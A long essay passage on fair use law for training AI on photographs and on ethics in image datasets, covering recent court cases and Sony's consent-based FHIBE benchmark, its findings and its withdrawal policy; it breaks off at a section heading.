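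News pictures are harder, because photographers generally take them without a release from the people in them. The sample in the London trial included photographs of the director Christopher Nolan and the actor Eric Dane. The judge examined in detail who had employed the photographer and whether his German contract gave Getty the copyright. She had no reason to ask whether Nolan or Dane minded the use of their faces, because the claims belonged to copyright and trade mark owners.

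## Fair use in the American courts

Getty's British case ended without a ruling on whether Stability needed permission to train on photographs. In the United States, that question depends on fair use, and no court there appears to have decided it yet for an image generator or a benchmark made of photographs. Judges have ruled on training with books and with summaries of legal opinions, so photographers and dataset builders have to argue from those cases.

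### The four factors

Fair use is a defence, so whoever copied the work has to prove it. Klehr Harrison's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling, a Delaware Federal Court Rejects* lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's value or potential market. The market effect and the purpose of the use usually count most.

To assess the purpose of a use, judges ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. Andy Warhol based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and Warhol's foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine for an issue about Prince. In 2023, the Supreme Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith, despite Warhol's distinctive style, because magazines license photographs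 like hers for the same purpose.

When courts consider the nature of the work, they give creative works more protection than factual ones. This factor slightly favours the photographer for most published photographs, but it rarely decides a case.

Copying a whole work normally counts against a finding of fair use, but in 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a search engine's thumbnails of Leslie Kelly's photographs were fair use. The search engine, Arriba Soft, had downloaded the photographs at full size, made thumbnails from them and deleted the large copies. The court reasoned that people could not have recognised the pictures from fragments and that a thumbnail was no substitute for the original.

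When judges assess harm to the market, they consider lost sales and lost licence fees. Counting lost fees can be circular, because the user owes a fee only if the use is not fair, which is what the court is trying to decide. Courts therefore tend to count only licensing markets that exist or are likely to develop. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York held that it was not fair use for scientists at the oil company Texaco to photocopy journal articles for their files, partly because publishers already sold licences for photocopying.

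### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in cases against companies that had trained language models on books without permission. Ohio State University Libraries notes that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market played a large role in both decisions.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training Anthropic's model on books was "exceedingly transformative" (quoted in Jahner, 2026, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*). The plaintiffs had not alleged that the model gave users copies of their books, but they argued that it would produce large numbers of competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining about schools teaching children to write.

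Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated copies separately. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a general library, whether or not it trained on them. He held that building this library was not fair use, although he allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement won approval in July 2026. The settlement concerned how Anthropic got the books, since Alsup had found the training itself lawful.

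In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but he thought training without permission would usually be unlawful. His main concern was market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce so many cheap new ones that people buy fewer by human authors, even if none of the new novels copies an old one. Chhabria wrote that it "can't be right" to excuse this just because the competing works do not infringe. But the authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on their side.

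Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about piracy. He treated Meta's downloads from pirate sites as a step towards training and judged the two together. The case continued on a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other people while downloading them.

Neither judge would count copyright owners' lost fees for training licences as market harm, because of the circularity problem. In late September 2026, Law360's *IP Notebook* still called dilution an "unsettled copyright theory".

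### A competitor's use of legal summaries

The first American appeal ruling on AI training concerned headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Editors write them for Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. A start-up called Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine, and Westlaw had refused to license its headnotes to the company because it was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal.

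Ross then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each one paired a legal question with several passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross's system learned from the memos which passages answer a question well. It answered lawyers' questions with passages from the opinions, which are in the public domain, and never showed them a headnote.

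Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, ruled against Ross in the trial court, reversing much of his earlier opinion. He found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that he found two fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, in favour of Thomson Reuters, and the other two, the nature of the work and the amount used, in favour of Ross.

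Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Its lawyer told the judges that the ruling threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution" (transcript, Third Circuit, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 2026). On 29 September 2026 the court upheld Bibas's decision. Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for "a highly similar purpose" while aspiring to be a direct competitor. Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched.

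Copyright owners see the ruling as a warning to the whole industry. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues this for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. Their best argument is that Ross lost even though its customers never saw a headnote. If a developer can lose without showing users any copied material, one whose model sometimes reproduces its training pictures is at greater risk.

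On the other side, Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to knowledge, calls the decision a disservice to fair use in its article *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It also thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a statement that can be made in very few ways. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule may well be such a statement. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who filed a brief in the case, had told Jahner that Bibas and Chhabria were both wrong to count competition from outputs that do not infringe. In her view, the law has historically been concerned with competition from works substantially similar to the original.

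AI companies can also argue that Ross has little bearing on their cases. The court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Jake Linford, a Florida law professor, predicted before the decision that a win for Thomson Reuters would be easy to confine to its facts.

The narrow reading fits the opinion better, because the court stressed that Ross wanted to replace Westlaw with a similar service. But the decision defeats the claim that training is always fair use. Ross reportedly intends to take the case to the Supreme Court (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

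### The Copyright Office's view

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its view in a May 2025 report on generative AI training, shortly before the two rulings on books. The report does not bind judges. It concludes that some training will be fair use and some will not, depending on where the works came from, what the model does and what controls apply to its outputs.

The Office thinks non-commercial research is likely to be fair if the resulting system cannot reproduce parts of the works. It thinks fair use is unlikely to cover a company that copies creative works from pirate sources to generate competing material when it could reasonably have bought a licence. Most cases will fall somewhere between these two. The Office considers training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection often transformative. But it rejects the argument that training is always transformative because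 machines learn as people do, since a person who studies a photograph does not keep a perfect copy or produce thousands of pictures a minute.

The Office also accepted market dilution as a harm, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Unlike Alsup and Chhabria, it would count lost fees for training licences where a market for them exists or is likely to develop. It recommended letting that market grow without government intervention for now.

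### What carries over to photographs

None of these rulings applies straightforwardly to pictures. Dilution should be much easier to prove for stock photographs than it was for the authors suing Meta, because a customer who needs a picture of a handshake will take almost any handshake, while a reader who wants a novel by a particular author will not usually accept a machine's imitation. The Ross ruling gives photographers little help with dilution, because Ross's system produced no new text.

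The market for training licences is also better established for pictures. Shutterstock has sold them since 2021, so lost fees are harder to dismiss as hypothetical. Bibas had accepted harm to a potential market for AI training data, so a judge who followed him could count lost licence fees as harm.

Photographs generally have stronger copyright protection than headnotes, which closely follow judicial opinions that nobody can copyright. Exceptions include plain product shots on a white background, for which the photographer makes fewer creative choices.

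The piracy ruling in Bartz applies less directly to image datasets, which come mostly from open web pages where the photographer or an agency often posted the picture. But a laboratory that downloads such a picture has not bought a copy, whereas Anthropic had bought the printed books. Some of those pages also display photographs without permission.

The closest equivalent of Ross in photography would be a new stock agency that trained its search engine on Getty's captions after Getty had refused to sell them. A company that trains a system to count bicycles is in a very different position, because nobody would buy a bicycle counter instead of a photograph. Both systems are non-generative, so whether a use is fair does not depend only on whether the system is generative.

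### A training copy and a benchmark copy

Suppose a research group downloads a professional photograph of a market stall. It could use the picture as one of several million in a training set, or publish it as one of 5,000 in a benchmark that anyone can download. The training column below draws on the rulings about text. No court has ruled on a benchmark, so the benchmark column is based on analogy.

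| Factor | Copy used for training | Copy published in a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Often transformative, but less so if the product serves the photographer's customers | Probably transformative, because the picture now measures how well software works |
| Nature of the work | Slightly favours the photographer | Slightly favours the photographer |
| Amount | The whole picture, though the public may never see any of it | The whole picture, and anyone can see it |
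| Market | Lost training licences; competing pictures if the model generates images | Lost benchmark licences; a free copy for anyone who wants the picture |

A benchmark has a good case for fair use when courts consider the purpose of the use. The photographer took the picture to show a market stall, and the researchers use it to test whether software can recognise one. Limiting access to non-commercial research, as ImageNet does, makes the case stronger. A company that tests products for sale has a weaker case, closer to that of Texaco, whose scientists were also doing research. The argument fails for pictures that someone made and sells for testing cameras or software, because the benchmark would then serve the same purpose as the original.

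The amount copied makes the biggest difference between training a model and publishing a benchmark. Bibas gave little weight to Ross's copying of whole headnotes and focused on how much was "thereby made accessible to a public", as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* quotes him. Lawyers who used Ross saw no headnotes, just as people who use a bicycle counter see no training pictures. Researchers who publish a benchmark's files cannot make this argument. They would have to rely on the Arriba Soft case instead, and show that other researchers need to see whole pictures and that small copies are enough.

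A generator trained on the stall picture can produce new pictures that compete with it in the market, but a benchmark cannot. The benchmark's small size weakens the case for fair use, because buying 5,000 licences is practical and a judge could well find that a market for them is likely to develop. Publishing full-size files would also let a calendar maker take the picture without paying, though that risk is slight if the longest side of each published copy is 300 pixels. Arguing that one picture is worth little does not help the researchers much, because judges also consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way.

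Training a bicycle counter probably has the strongest claim to fair use, and training a generator that competes with stock photographs has the weakest. A benchmark falls somewhere between. Its builders can strengthen their claim by publishing links instead of pictures, or by keeping the pictures on a private server where other teams submit their software for testing, so that they stay almost as hidden as training data. Printing the photograph of the stall in a paper to discuss a system's mistake is a separate use, and it has a good claim of its own because criticism and research are among the purposes listed in the statute.

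### Where the image cases stand

Three American lawsuits about image generators could produce the first fair use rulings on pictures. All three are in California, so neither the Third Circuit's decision nor the rulings on books will bind the judges.

The oldest case is Andersen v. Stability AI, which a group of artists filed in January 2023. The defendants are now Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the artists pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work. On 28 September 2026 he postponed the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, as PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports. He will then consider whether the artists can represent a wider class and whether he can decide the case without a trial. He has set no trial date, and the artists will have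 waited at least four and a half years for an answer on fair use.

Getty first sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023. It dropped that case in August 2025 and filed again in California, where Stability accepted the court's jurisdiction. Getty alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Stability had not challenged the copyright claim at this stage, according to Thompson (2026) in *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd*. Her order of 23 April 2026 dealt with the other six claims, although Bloomberg Law reports that she found the copyright claim sufficient to go forward.

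The judge let five of Getty's claims against Stability proceed, mostly on trade marks. She dismissed a sixth, which accused Stability of providing false copyright information in the form of distorted watermarks, because Getty had not shown that Stability meant the watermarks to help anyone infringe. Getty itself described them as by-products of a model that had memorised features of its training pictures. The judge let Getty amend this claim. Getty also alleges that customers are moving from stock photography to generated images, which could matter a great deal for the market factor in fair use. This case is still about training, unlike the one the High Court decided. The judge set a jury trial for January 2028.

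The newest of the three suits is the only one limited to a single type of photograph. EVOX Productions, which licenses pictures of cars, sued Stability, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in July 2026. It alleges that the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion included about 104,000 of its photographs. On 12 October, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the case. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises their motions.

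Stability argues that training a general-purpose image model on the photographs was fair use as a matter of law. That is ambitious at this stage, because the judge has to accept the facts in the complaint and fair use usually depends on evidence about the market. Stability also argues that EVOX sued too late, because copyright owners have three years to sue and both Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. EVOX can reply that the three years often start only when the owner discovered the copying or should have. This matters to photographers generally, because few would have thought to search a list of billions of links in 2022.

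On outputs, Stability says EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. Copyright protects a photographer's choices of angle and lighting in a particular picture, but not a general style. Stability also says that its users, not the company, generate the images. Runway and DeviantArt say they did not train the model, and DeviantArt says it only used the finished one. The court has not ruled and has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027.

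A ruling for EVOX would help agencies and professional photographers much more than people who appear in photographs, because nobody in the case is suing over the use of a person's face.

### Whose reasons count

Courts applying the four fair use factors do not weigh the interests of a person in a photograph unless that person also owns the copyright. In one case, a driver sold pictures of two Latin American celebrities' secret wedding to a gossip magazine. The couple owned the copyright, and in 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected the magazine's fair use defence. If the photographer had kept the copyright, the couple would have had no copyright claim, although the intrusion would have been the same.

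The purpose factor can even work against the person photographed. A new use is more likely to be fair if its purpose is very different from the original one, but people agree to a photograph with particular uses in mind and are most likely to resent uses far from those. For example, using a wedding picture to train face recognition is arguably highly transformative, but the bride might object for the same reason, because she expected the picture to go in an album.

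The market factor also gives little weight to a photographer's non-commercial objections. Nick Alt, who put his pictures on Flickr under a non-commercial licence and found them in MegaFace, objected to the use itself. If he had no plans to sell pictures for machine learning, a court would see little lost income, whereas an agency that sells training licences can point to lost fees. The market factor therefore tends to protect photographers who would have sold a licence better than those who would have refused.

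The Supreme Court has held that asking for permission and being refused does not count against a user whose use is otherwise fair. This rule makes sense for parody and criticism, because otherwise their targets could veto them. Thomson Reuters still argued that Ross acted in bad faith by getting headnotes through a contractor after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Ethically, a user needs a good reason to go around a refusal, and wanting to sell a cheaper version of the rights holder's product is a poor reason.

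In that case, law and ethics lead to the same conclusion. Most people would see something wrong in using a person's work, without asking or paying, to take away that person's customers. Thomson Reuters called the copying "theft" in a brief that Hughes quotes in *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, but the word is too strong, because Westlaw kept its headnotes. The market factor reflects the ethical objection fairly well, and market dilution extends it to photographers who lose work to a generator trained on their pictures. The wrong is clearest when the photographer depends on the trade for a living and the developer could easily have paid.

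The other factors also make some moral sense. Judges can give weight to research that benefits the public when they consider the purpose of a use. Considering how much the public can see discourages people from exposing more than they need, which incidentally protects the people photographed. Fewer strangers see the face of the woman behind the market stall if a benchmark is kept on a private server, although a court would be concerned with the photographer's picture rather than her face.

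A legal win also doesn't settle whether the use was fair to the people affected. The digital rights group EFF thinks AI developers have the better argument on fair use, but accepts that creators have "a legitimate gripe". A developer who shares that view could pay photographers even if no court would require it. The people in the photographs, such as the woman at the market stall, would still not have been asked for permission.

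## FHIBE: a benchmark built on consent and payment

In November 2025 Sony AI, Sony's research company, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"). It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. Before the release, Sony AI got their consent and had its contractors pay them. Developers can use the benchmark to check whether software that detects, recognises or describes people works worse for some groups than for others.

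*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets used for the same purpose. Most were built from scraped pictures, and their makers had withdrawn seven of the 27. Only four mentioned consent. Even Dollar Street, which explains how its makers got consent, does not say that the people pictured agreed to the use of their pictures in AI.

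### Participants, photographers and bystanders

Sony hired data vendors, companies that recruit people online for small paid tasks. Participants sent in up to ten pictures of themselves, old or new. If a picture included a second person, that person also had to sign a consent form.

People often don't own the copyright in pictures of themselves, because someone else took them. At least 70% of each vendor's pictures had to show the participant's whole body, which is hard to do in a selfie, so friends or relatives probably took many of them. Sony therefore required a signed copyright agreement for every picture, in addition to the consent form. Even paid professionals had difficulty getting both. Of the 21,835 pictures that passed a first quality check, Xiang and colleagues rejected 5,855, more than a quarter, because of problems with one form or the other. A signed form also doesn't prove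 that a participant asked the friend who took the picture.

To remove bystanders from the pictures, Sony had workers mark people in the background, along with details such as number plates and bank cards. An image generator then painted over them with plausible scenery, and reviewers checked every picture. About 10% of the pictures needed such changes, which made no significant difference to the results on the four tasks tested. Painting over bystanders protects them better than blurring, which leaves clothes and tattoos visible.

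The image generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B. Sony therefore protected people who had not agreed to be in its benchmark by using software trained on pictures of other people without their consent. Retouching about a thousand pictures by hand would have been slow but possible.

Payment may also have attracted people who submitted pictures of somebody else. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious pictures of 1,718 people, some because the same pictures appeared online. They then searched by hand for 400 of the 2,017 people who were left and found 14 of them online. At that rate, several dozen similar cases probably remain among the people they didn't search for, though a match doesn't prove fraud, since people also post pictures of themselves. Sony could have caught more impostors by asking for identity documents. According to Sony AI's *The FHIBE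 Team* (2025), it decided against this to protect participants' privacy.

### What participants agreed to

According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants agreed that Sony could share their pictures and biometric data publicly, that others could use these to evaluate and improve AI systems, including commercial ones, and that the data could go to countries with weaker privacy protection. Sony told them that strangers might misuse their pictures for deepfakes, false online profiles, advertising or politics. Models usually learn far less from a stock photographer's release form.

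It is less certain that everyone understood the consent form. All the documents were in English, and participants had to answer two out of three multiple-choice language questions correctly. In one, they had to choose a synonym for "significant". Someone could easily pass that test and still struggle with a form about biometric data.

Sony excluded children and vulnerable adults, as well as residents of mainland China, countries under American sanctions, and the American states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag do not explain the choice of states, but legal risk is a likely reason for excluding Illinois, where residents can sue over face scans under the state's biometric law. Sony accepted residents of the European Union and gave every participant a right to withdraw, which many countries' laws do not require.

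### What they were paid

Sony told its vendors to pay participants at least their country's minimum wage for the estimated time the task took. The median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that minimum. The sums were still small, since more than 70% of the pictures came from lower-middle-income countries, where minimum wages are low. Sony paid its vendors an average of $10.75 per picture, so participants can't have received more than that on average.

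Higher pay would not necessarily have improved the consent. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) warn that money can become an inducement when people take part out of need. All six people who wrote it also worked on FHIBE. A few dollars for existing holiday pictures is unlikely to pressure many people, but the vendors offered more to hard-to-recruit groups. Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged some people to lie about who they were.

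### Which uses the terms forbid

Sony wrote its own licence for FHIBE, with far more specific limits than a Creative Commons licence. Under the terms at release, companies could test products on FHIBE, but the only models anyone could train on it were tools for detecting or reducing bias. Users could not try to identify the people pictured or predict sensitive traits such as religion or political opinion. They also could not use FHIBE to evaluate systems for emotion recognition or law enforcement, or certain high-risk systems in schools, workplaces and immigration.

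The ban on training keeps the benchmark useful, because a model trained on the test pictures will get a misleadingly good score. The ban also reduces the risk that an image generator will reproduce a participant's face.

Sony gave access to anyone who registered with a valid email address and accepted the terms. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* had recommended that makers of sensitive datasets consider reviewing each request, because they can hardly enforce restrictions once other people have the files. Instant access makes it easier to test for bias, which was the project's purpose, but participants must rely on strangers to follow the terms.

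### What the tests found

Most older datasets record annotators' guesses about a person's age, race or gender. In FHIBE, participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, as well as details such as hairstyle. Annotators then marked the outlines of bodies and the positions of joints and facial features.

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on the pictures and compared their scores for different groups. They measured each gap by dividing the worst group's median score by the best group's and subtracting the result from one. If the medians were 0.72 and 0.90, for example, the gap would be 0.2. To avoid counting chance differences as bias, they included only groups of at least ten people and required stronger evidence when they compared more pairs of groups.

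The models tended to do best for people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst for people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, though this varied between models. Software for finding faces was more accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he". For one model, this was partly because more of the men were bald. Software for deciding whether two pictures show the same person was less accurate for people who use "she", apparently because their hairstyles varied more from picture to picture. Knowing this, a developer can make the software less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more pictures of women.

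The extra detail also helped explain a contradiction between benchmarks. Software for detecting people was more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, a benchmark of pictures licensed from a third party. Xiang and colleagues found that one model's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE pictures in which most of the body was visible, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about skin colour.

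The team also tested two models that connect pictures with language. CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she", as if a man were the default person. It also linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief" when the team asked about a person's occupation. Both models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems, but developers can run the same tests on newer ones.

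### What ten thousand pictures can and cannot do

FHIBE is tiny compared with the scraped datasets. MegaFace had 4.75 million faces, ImageNet has about 14 million pictures, and LAION-5B lists 5.85 billion, or roughly 567,000 for each picture in FHIBE.

A test does not need so many pictures. If a system gets half of 10,000 independent pictures right, the margin of error on its score is about one percentage point either way, and testing it on a billion pictures would add precision that hardly anyone needs. FHIBE's margin is somewhat wider because it has several pictures of each person, so its pictures are not all independent.

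FHIBE has too few pictures to measure performance reliably for many small groups. Combining pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine pictures each. With nine pictures, the margin of error can exceed 30 percentage points. FHIBE can therefore show that a system works worse for older people, but often not that it works worse for older women with a particular skin tone and ancestry.

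Pictures that people choose to submit also differ from pictures taken without their knowledge. The people in FHIBE are usually close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Xiang and colleagues measured visual diversity with a score that rises as the pictures in a dataset look less alike.

| Dataset | Size | Consent from the people pictured | Visual diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v1 | 45,186 videos | Yes | 28.7 |
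| Casual Conversations v2 | 26,467 videos | Yes | 41.9 |
| FHIBE | 10,318 pictures | Yes | 69.6 |
| FACET | 31,702 pictures | No | 93.5 |
| MIAP (part used for testing) | 13,762 pictures | No | 151.2 |

FHIBE is much more varied than the other two datasets with consent, but less varied than the two without it. Many models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped benchmarks, probably in part because its pictures are easier. A good score may therefore overstate how well a system will work in a crowded street. FHIBE contains no children, so it can't be used to test whether a car's software detects them as reliably as adults.

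The pictures for FHIBE cost Sony about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000. The total is about $74 for each picture in the finished benchmark, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it at least part-time. Even at $10.75 per picture, a training dataset as large as LAION-5B would cost about $63 billion. Xiang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, and they call for research into ethical collection at the scale needed for training.

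The cost depends heavily on what the pictures show. GeoDE, a dataset of objects photographed around the world, cost $1.08 per picture, not counting researchers' time. At that price, 14 million pictures of objects, roughly the size of ImageNet, would cost about $15 million, which a large company could easily afford. The common claim that consent is impossible at scale is therefore much more plausible for billions of varied pictures than for a training set of that size.

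### Withdrawing from a benchmark that should stay fixed

A participant can leave FHIBE at any time, for any reason, and keep the money. In the process Hutiri and Hoag describe, the participant writes to Sony by email or through the website, and Sony checks their identity and deals with the request within 30 days. It then releases a new version without their pictures and tells every registered user to delete the old one. Where possible, it replaces each withdrawn picture with one of someone similar in age, pronouns and ancestry. Sony therefore has to keep a list of everyone who downloads the dataset, as well as participants' contact details, which it stores separately from the pictures.

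Jinru Xue, who managed FHIBE's data, told Sony AI about worrying that this promise would lead people to pull out and leave the team "with nothing". The more likely problem is that researchers can no longer compare scores exactly after a withdrawal. A typical participant has about six pictures, so one withdrawal can change a model's overall accuracy by at most about 0.06 percentage points. But in a group of nine pictures, the same withdrawal could remove most of them. Adding a replacement of similar age and ancestry keeps the group the same size, but the new pictures may be easier or harder for a model.

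FHIBE cannot archive its old versions, as other benchmarks could, because the archive would still contain the pictures of anyone who had withdrawn. Researchers can rerun an older model on the new version, but not if a company has retired the model. A simple precaution is to record each model's score on every picture, along with the version number. When someone withdraws, other researchers can then exclude the scores for that person's pictures and recalculate the old result without seeing the pictures. New models will still be tested on a slightly different set of pictures, but this is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of letting people withdraw.

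The right to withdraw is limited. "You can take your data back," said Tiffany Georgievski, a lawyer on the project. Participants can remove their pictures from Sony's copy, but under their consent form, withdrawal does not affect papers, software or other technology that people have already made with the data. If users obey the ban on training, this limit is less serious than it would be for an ordinary training set.

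In October 2026 Sony moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, and applied the deletion rule to everyone. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) state that all earlier dataset licences have ended and that anyone who downloaded FHIBE from Sony's site must delete every copy. To keep using it, they must get it from the new host under a new licence. Sony cannot see whether people comply, but anyone who keeps a copy is now breaking a contract.

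### JAFFE in the gallery

Even careful consent can fail when pictures reach people who want to use them for other purposes. In 1996 Michael Lyons and two colleagues photographed a small group of Japanese women posing facial expressions, for a study of how people perceive expressions. They shared the pictures, called JAFFE, with other scientists. The women had agreed to the pictures being used in non-commercial scientific research and printed, to a limited extent, in scholarly articles.

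In September 2019 Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford, who had also made ImageNet Roulette, opened an exhibition called "Training Humans" at the Fondazione Prada in Milan. It showed the public the kinds of pictures computer vision systems learn from, including pictures from JAFFE. The pictures then appeared in a second show, at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant.

In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) argues that this broke both JAFFE's terms and the agreement with the women. Visitors paid to enter, the museum sold a catalogue with JAFFE pictures in it, and visitors' photographs of the display spread across social media. One that clearly showed a woman's face appeared for sale at Getty Images. She was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her. Getty took the photograph down after several days of emails and calls, but Lyons could not get all the other copies removed. The exhibitors'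 essay criticising the use of people's pictures without consent also had another JAFFE face as its icon for about 11 months.

Crawford said in an interview that anyone who recognised a face in the exhibition could have it removed. Lyons replies that consent has to come first. A woman in Japan was also unlikely to see her own picture at an exhibition in Milan.

The account of the exhibitors' side comes mainly from Lyons, their critic, who helped to make JAFFE, but there is a reasonable case for them. The public can't easily judge datasets that only researchers see, and a curator who needed permission from a dataset's makers could show only the ones whose makers welcomed criticism. The Fondazione Prada also told Lyons that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research. That is hard to accept for a ticketed show, though the exhibition could still be valuable as criticism.

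This case justifies going against the wishes of a dataset's makers, but not those of the women in the photographs. JAFFE's terms protected the women as well as the scientists. Paglen and Crawford could have asked the women for permission through Lyons, hired people to pose the same expressions, or obscured the faces, as Naggita and colleagues did with their Flickr pictures.

Lyons's standard also raises the question of whether the women photographed for JAFFE agreed to its later uses. It began as a psychology project, but Lyons later worked with a computer scientist who used it to teach software to classify expressions, and many other researchers have since used it as a benchmark. These uses fit the wording "non-commercial scientific research", but it is less clear whether the women expected them in 1996, since they had agreed to help with a study of human perception. FHIBE's participants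 at least knew that their pictures were for testing AI. But because that purpose is narrow, someone who wanted to put the pictures in a critical exhibition would need fresh consent.

### Why ethics boards often exempt public pictures

Sony submitted FHIBE to an outside ethics board, which approved it before collection began. A university told the makers of LAION, a dataset of billions of pictures, that they needed no review. Ethics boards mainly oversee research on human subjects, and Andrews and colleagues explain that the usual definition of such research treats existing public data as minimal risk. The rules come from medicine, where the main danger is to the person taking part in the experiment. They suit a historian studying old newspapers, who would gain little from a review.

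For photographs, however, the exemption rewards teams for not asking for consent. A team that asks 2,000 people for permission has to go through a review, which it could often avoid by copying millions of faces without asking. The exemption also doesn't account for the fact that a dataset can expose an obscure picture, as LAION-5B did with the picture of the two preschool boys in Perth. Even when a board reviews a project, it may not consider wider effects on society, such as more surveillance.

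Conferences did not fill the gap. The code of ethics at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to follow established procedures for research on people. But in 2023, Andrews and colleagues found that this requirement applied only when researchers or their systems interacted directly with participants, so it did not cover scraping. Computer vision conferences had not yet adopted ethics reviews. Conferences can revise such rules every year, so a team should check the current ones before it collects pictures.

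### What the makers of a new dataset should be able to show

Andrews and colleagues recommend writing a purpose statement before collecting any pictures. It should explain why the dataset is needed, what it should contain, and who may use it and for what. Other researchers could review the statement in advance, as some journals already do with plans for experiments. A description written afterwards is less useful because researchers can adjust the purpose to fit what they collected.

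They also recommend getting informed consent, in plain language, from everyone who can be identified. A guardian should consent for children and for adults who cannot fully protect their own interests, but the person pictured should also agree, and a refusal should be final. Everyone should be able to withdraw easily, including without using the internet. Andrews and colleagues also suggest letting participants choose which uses to allow as they arise, or having a board of representative participants decide, though they note that a dataset's size may affect how feasible this is. Either approach would have given the women in JAFFE a say about the exhibition.

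Some of the legal argument behind these recommendations is too broad. Like Hong and colleagues, Andrews and colleagues treat every picture of a face as biometric data, and they conclude that European law requires consent for it. A team that does not try to identify anyone may be able to use a street scene lawfully without asking everyone in it. There are still ethical reasons to ask, and they are strongest when the pictures are collected for the faces in them.

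For a benchmark of a few thousand pictures, the makers could reasonably record who took each picture, what the photographer licensed, who appears in it, what those people agreed to, and how any bystanders were handled. Reviewers could ask to see a sample of these records without publishing anyone's name. A furniture benchmark would need much less record-keeping, since most of its pictures don't need to show anyone. Conferences and journals can require these records before they accept a paper, just as the IEEE now refuses papers that include the Lena image.

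## Arguments for and against duties beyond the law

Copyright law did not require Sony to ask the people in FHIBE for consent, and the makers of most earlier datasets do not seem to have asked. Whether they should have is an ethical question, and most of the philosophers and lawyers who have discussed it were writing about artists and image generators. Their arguments need some adjustment for photographs, because a painter is usually the only person with a strong claim to a painting, while a photograph of a stranger involves a photographer and a subject who may want different things.

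### What people expected when they shared a picture

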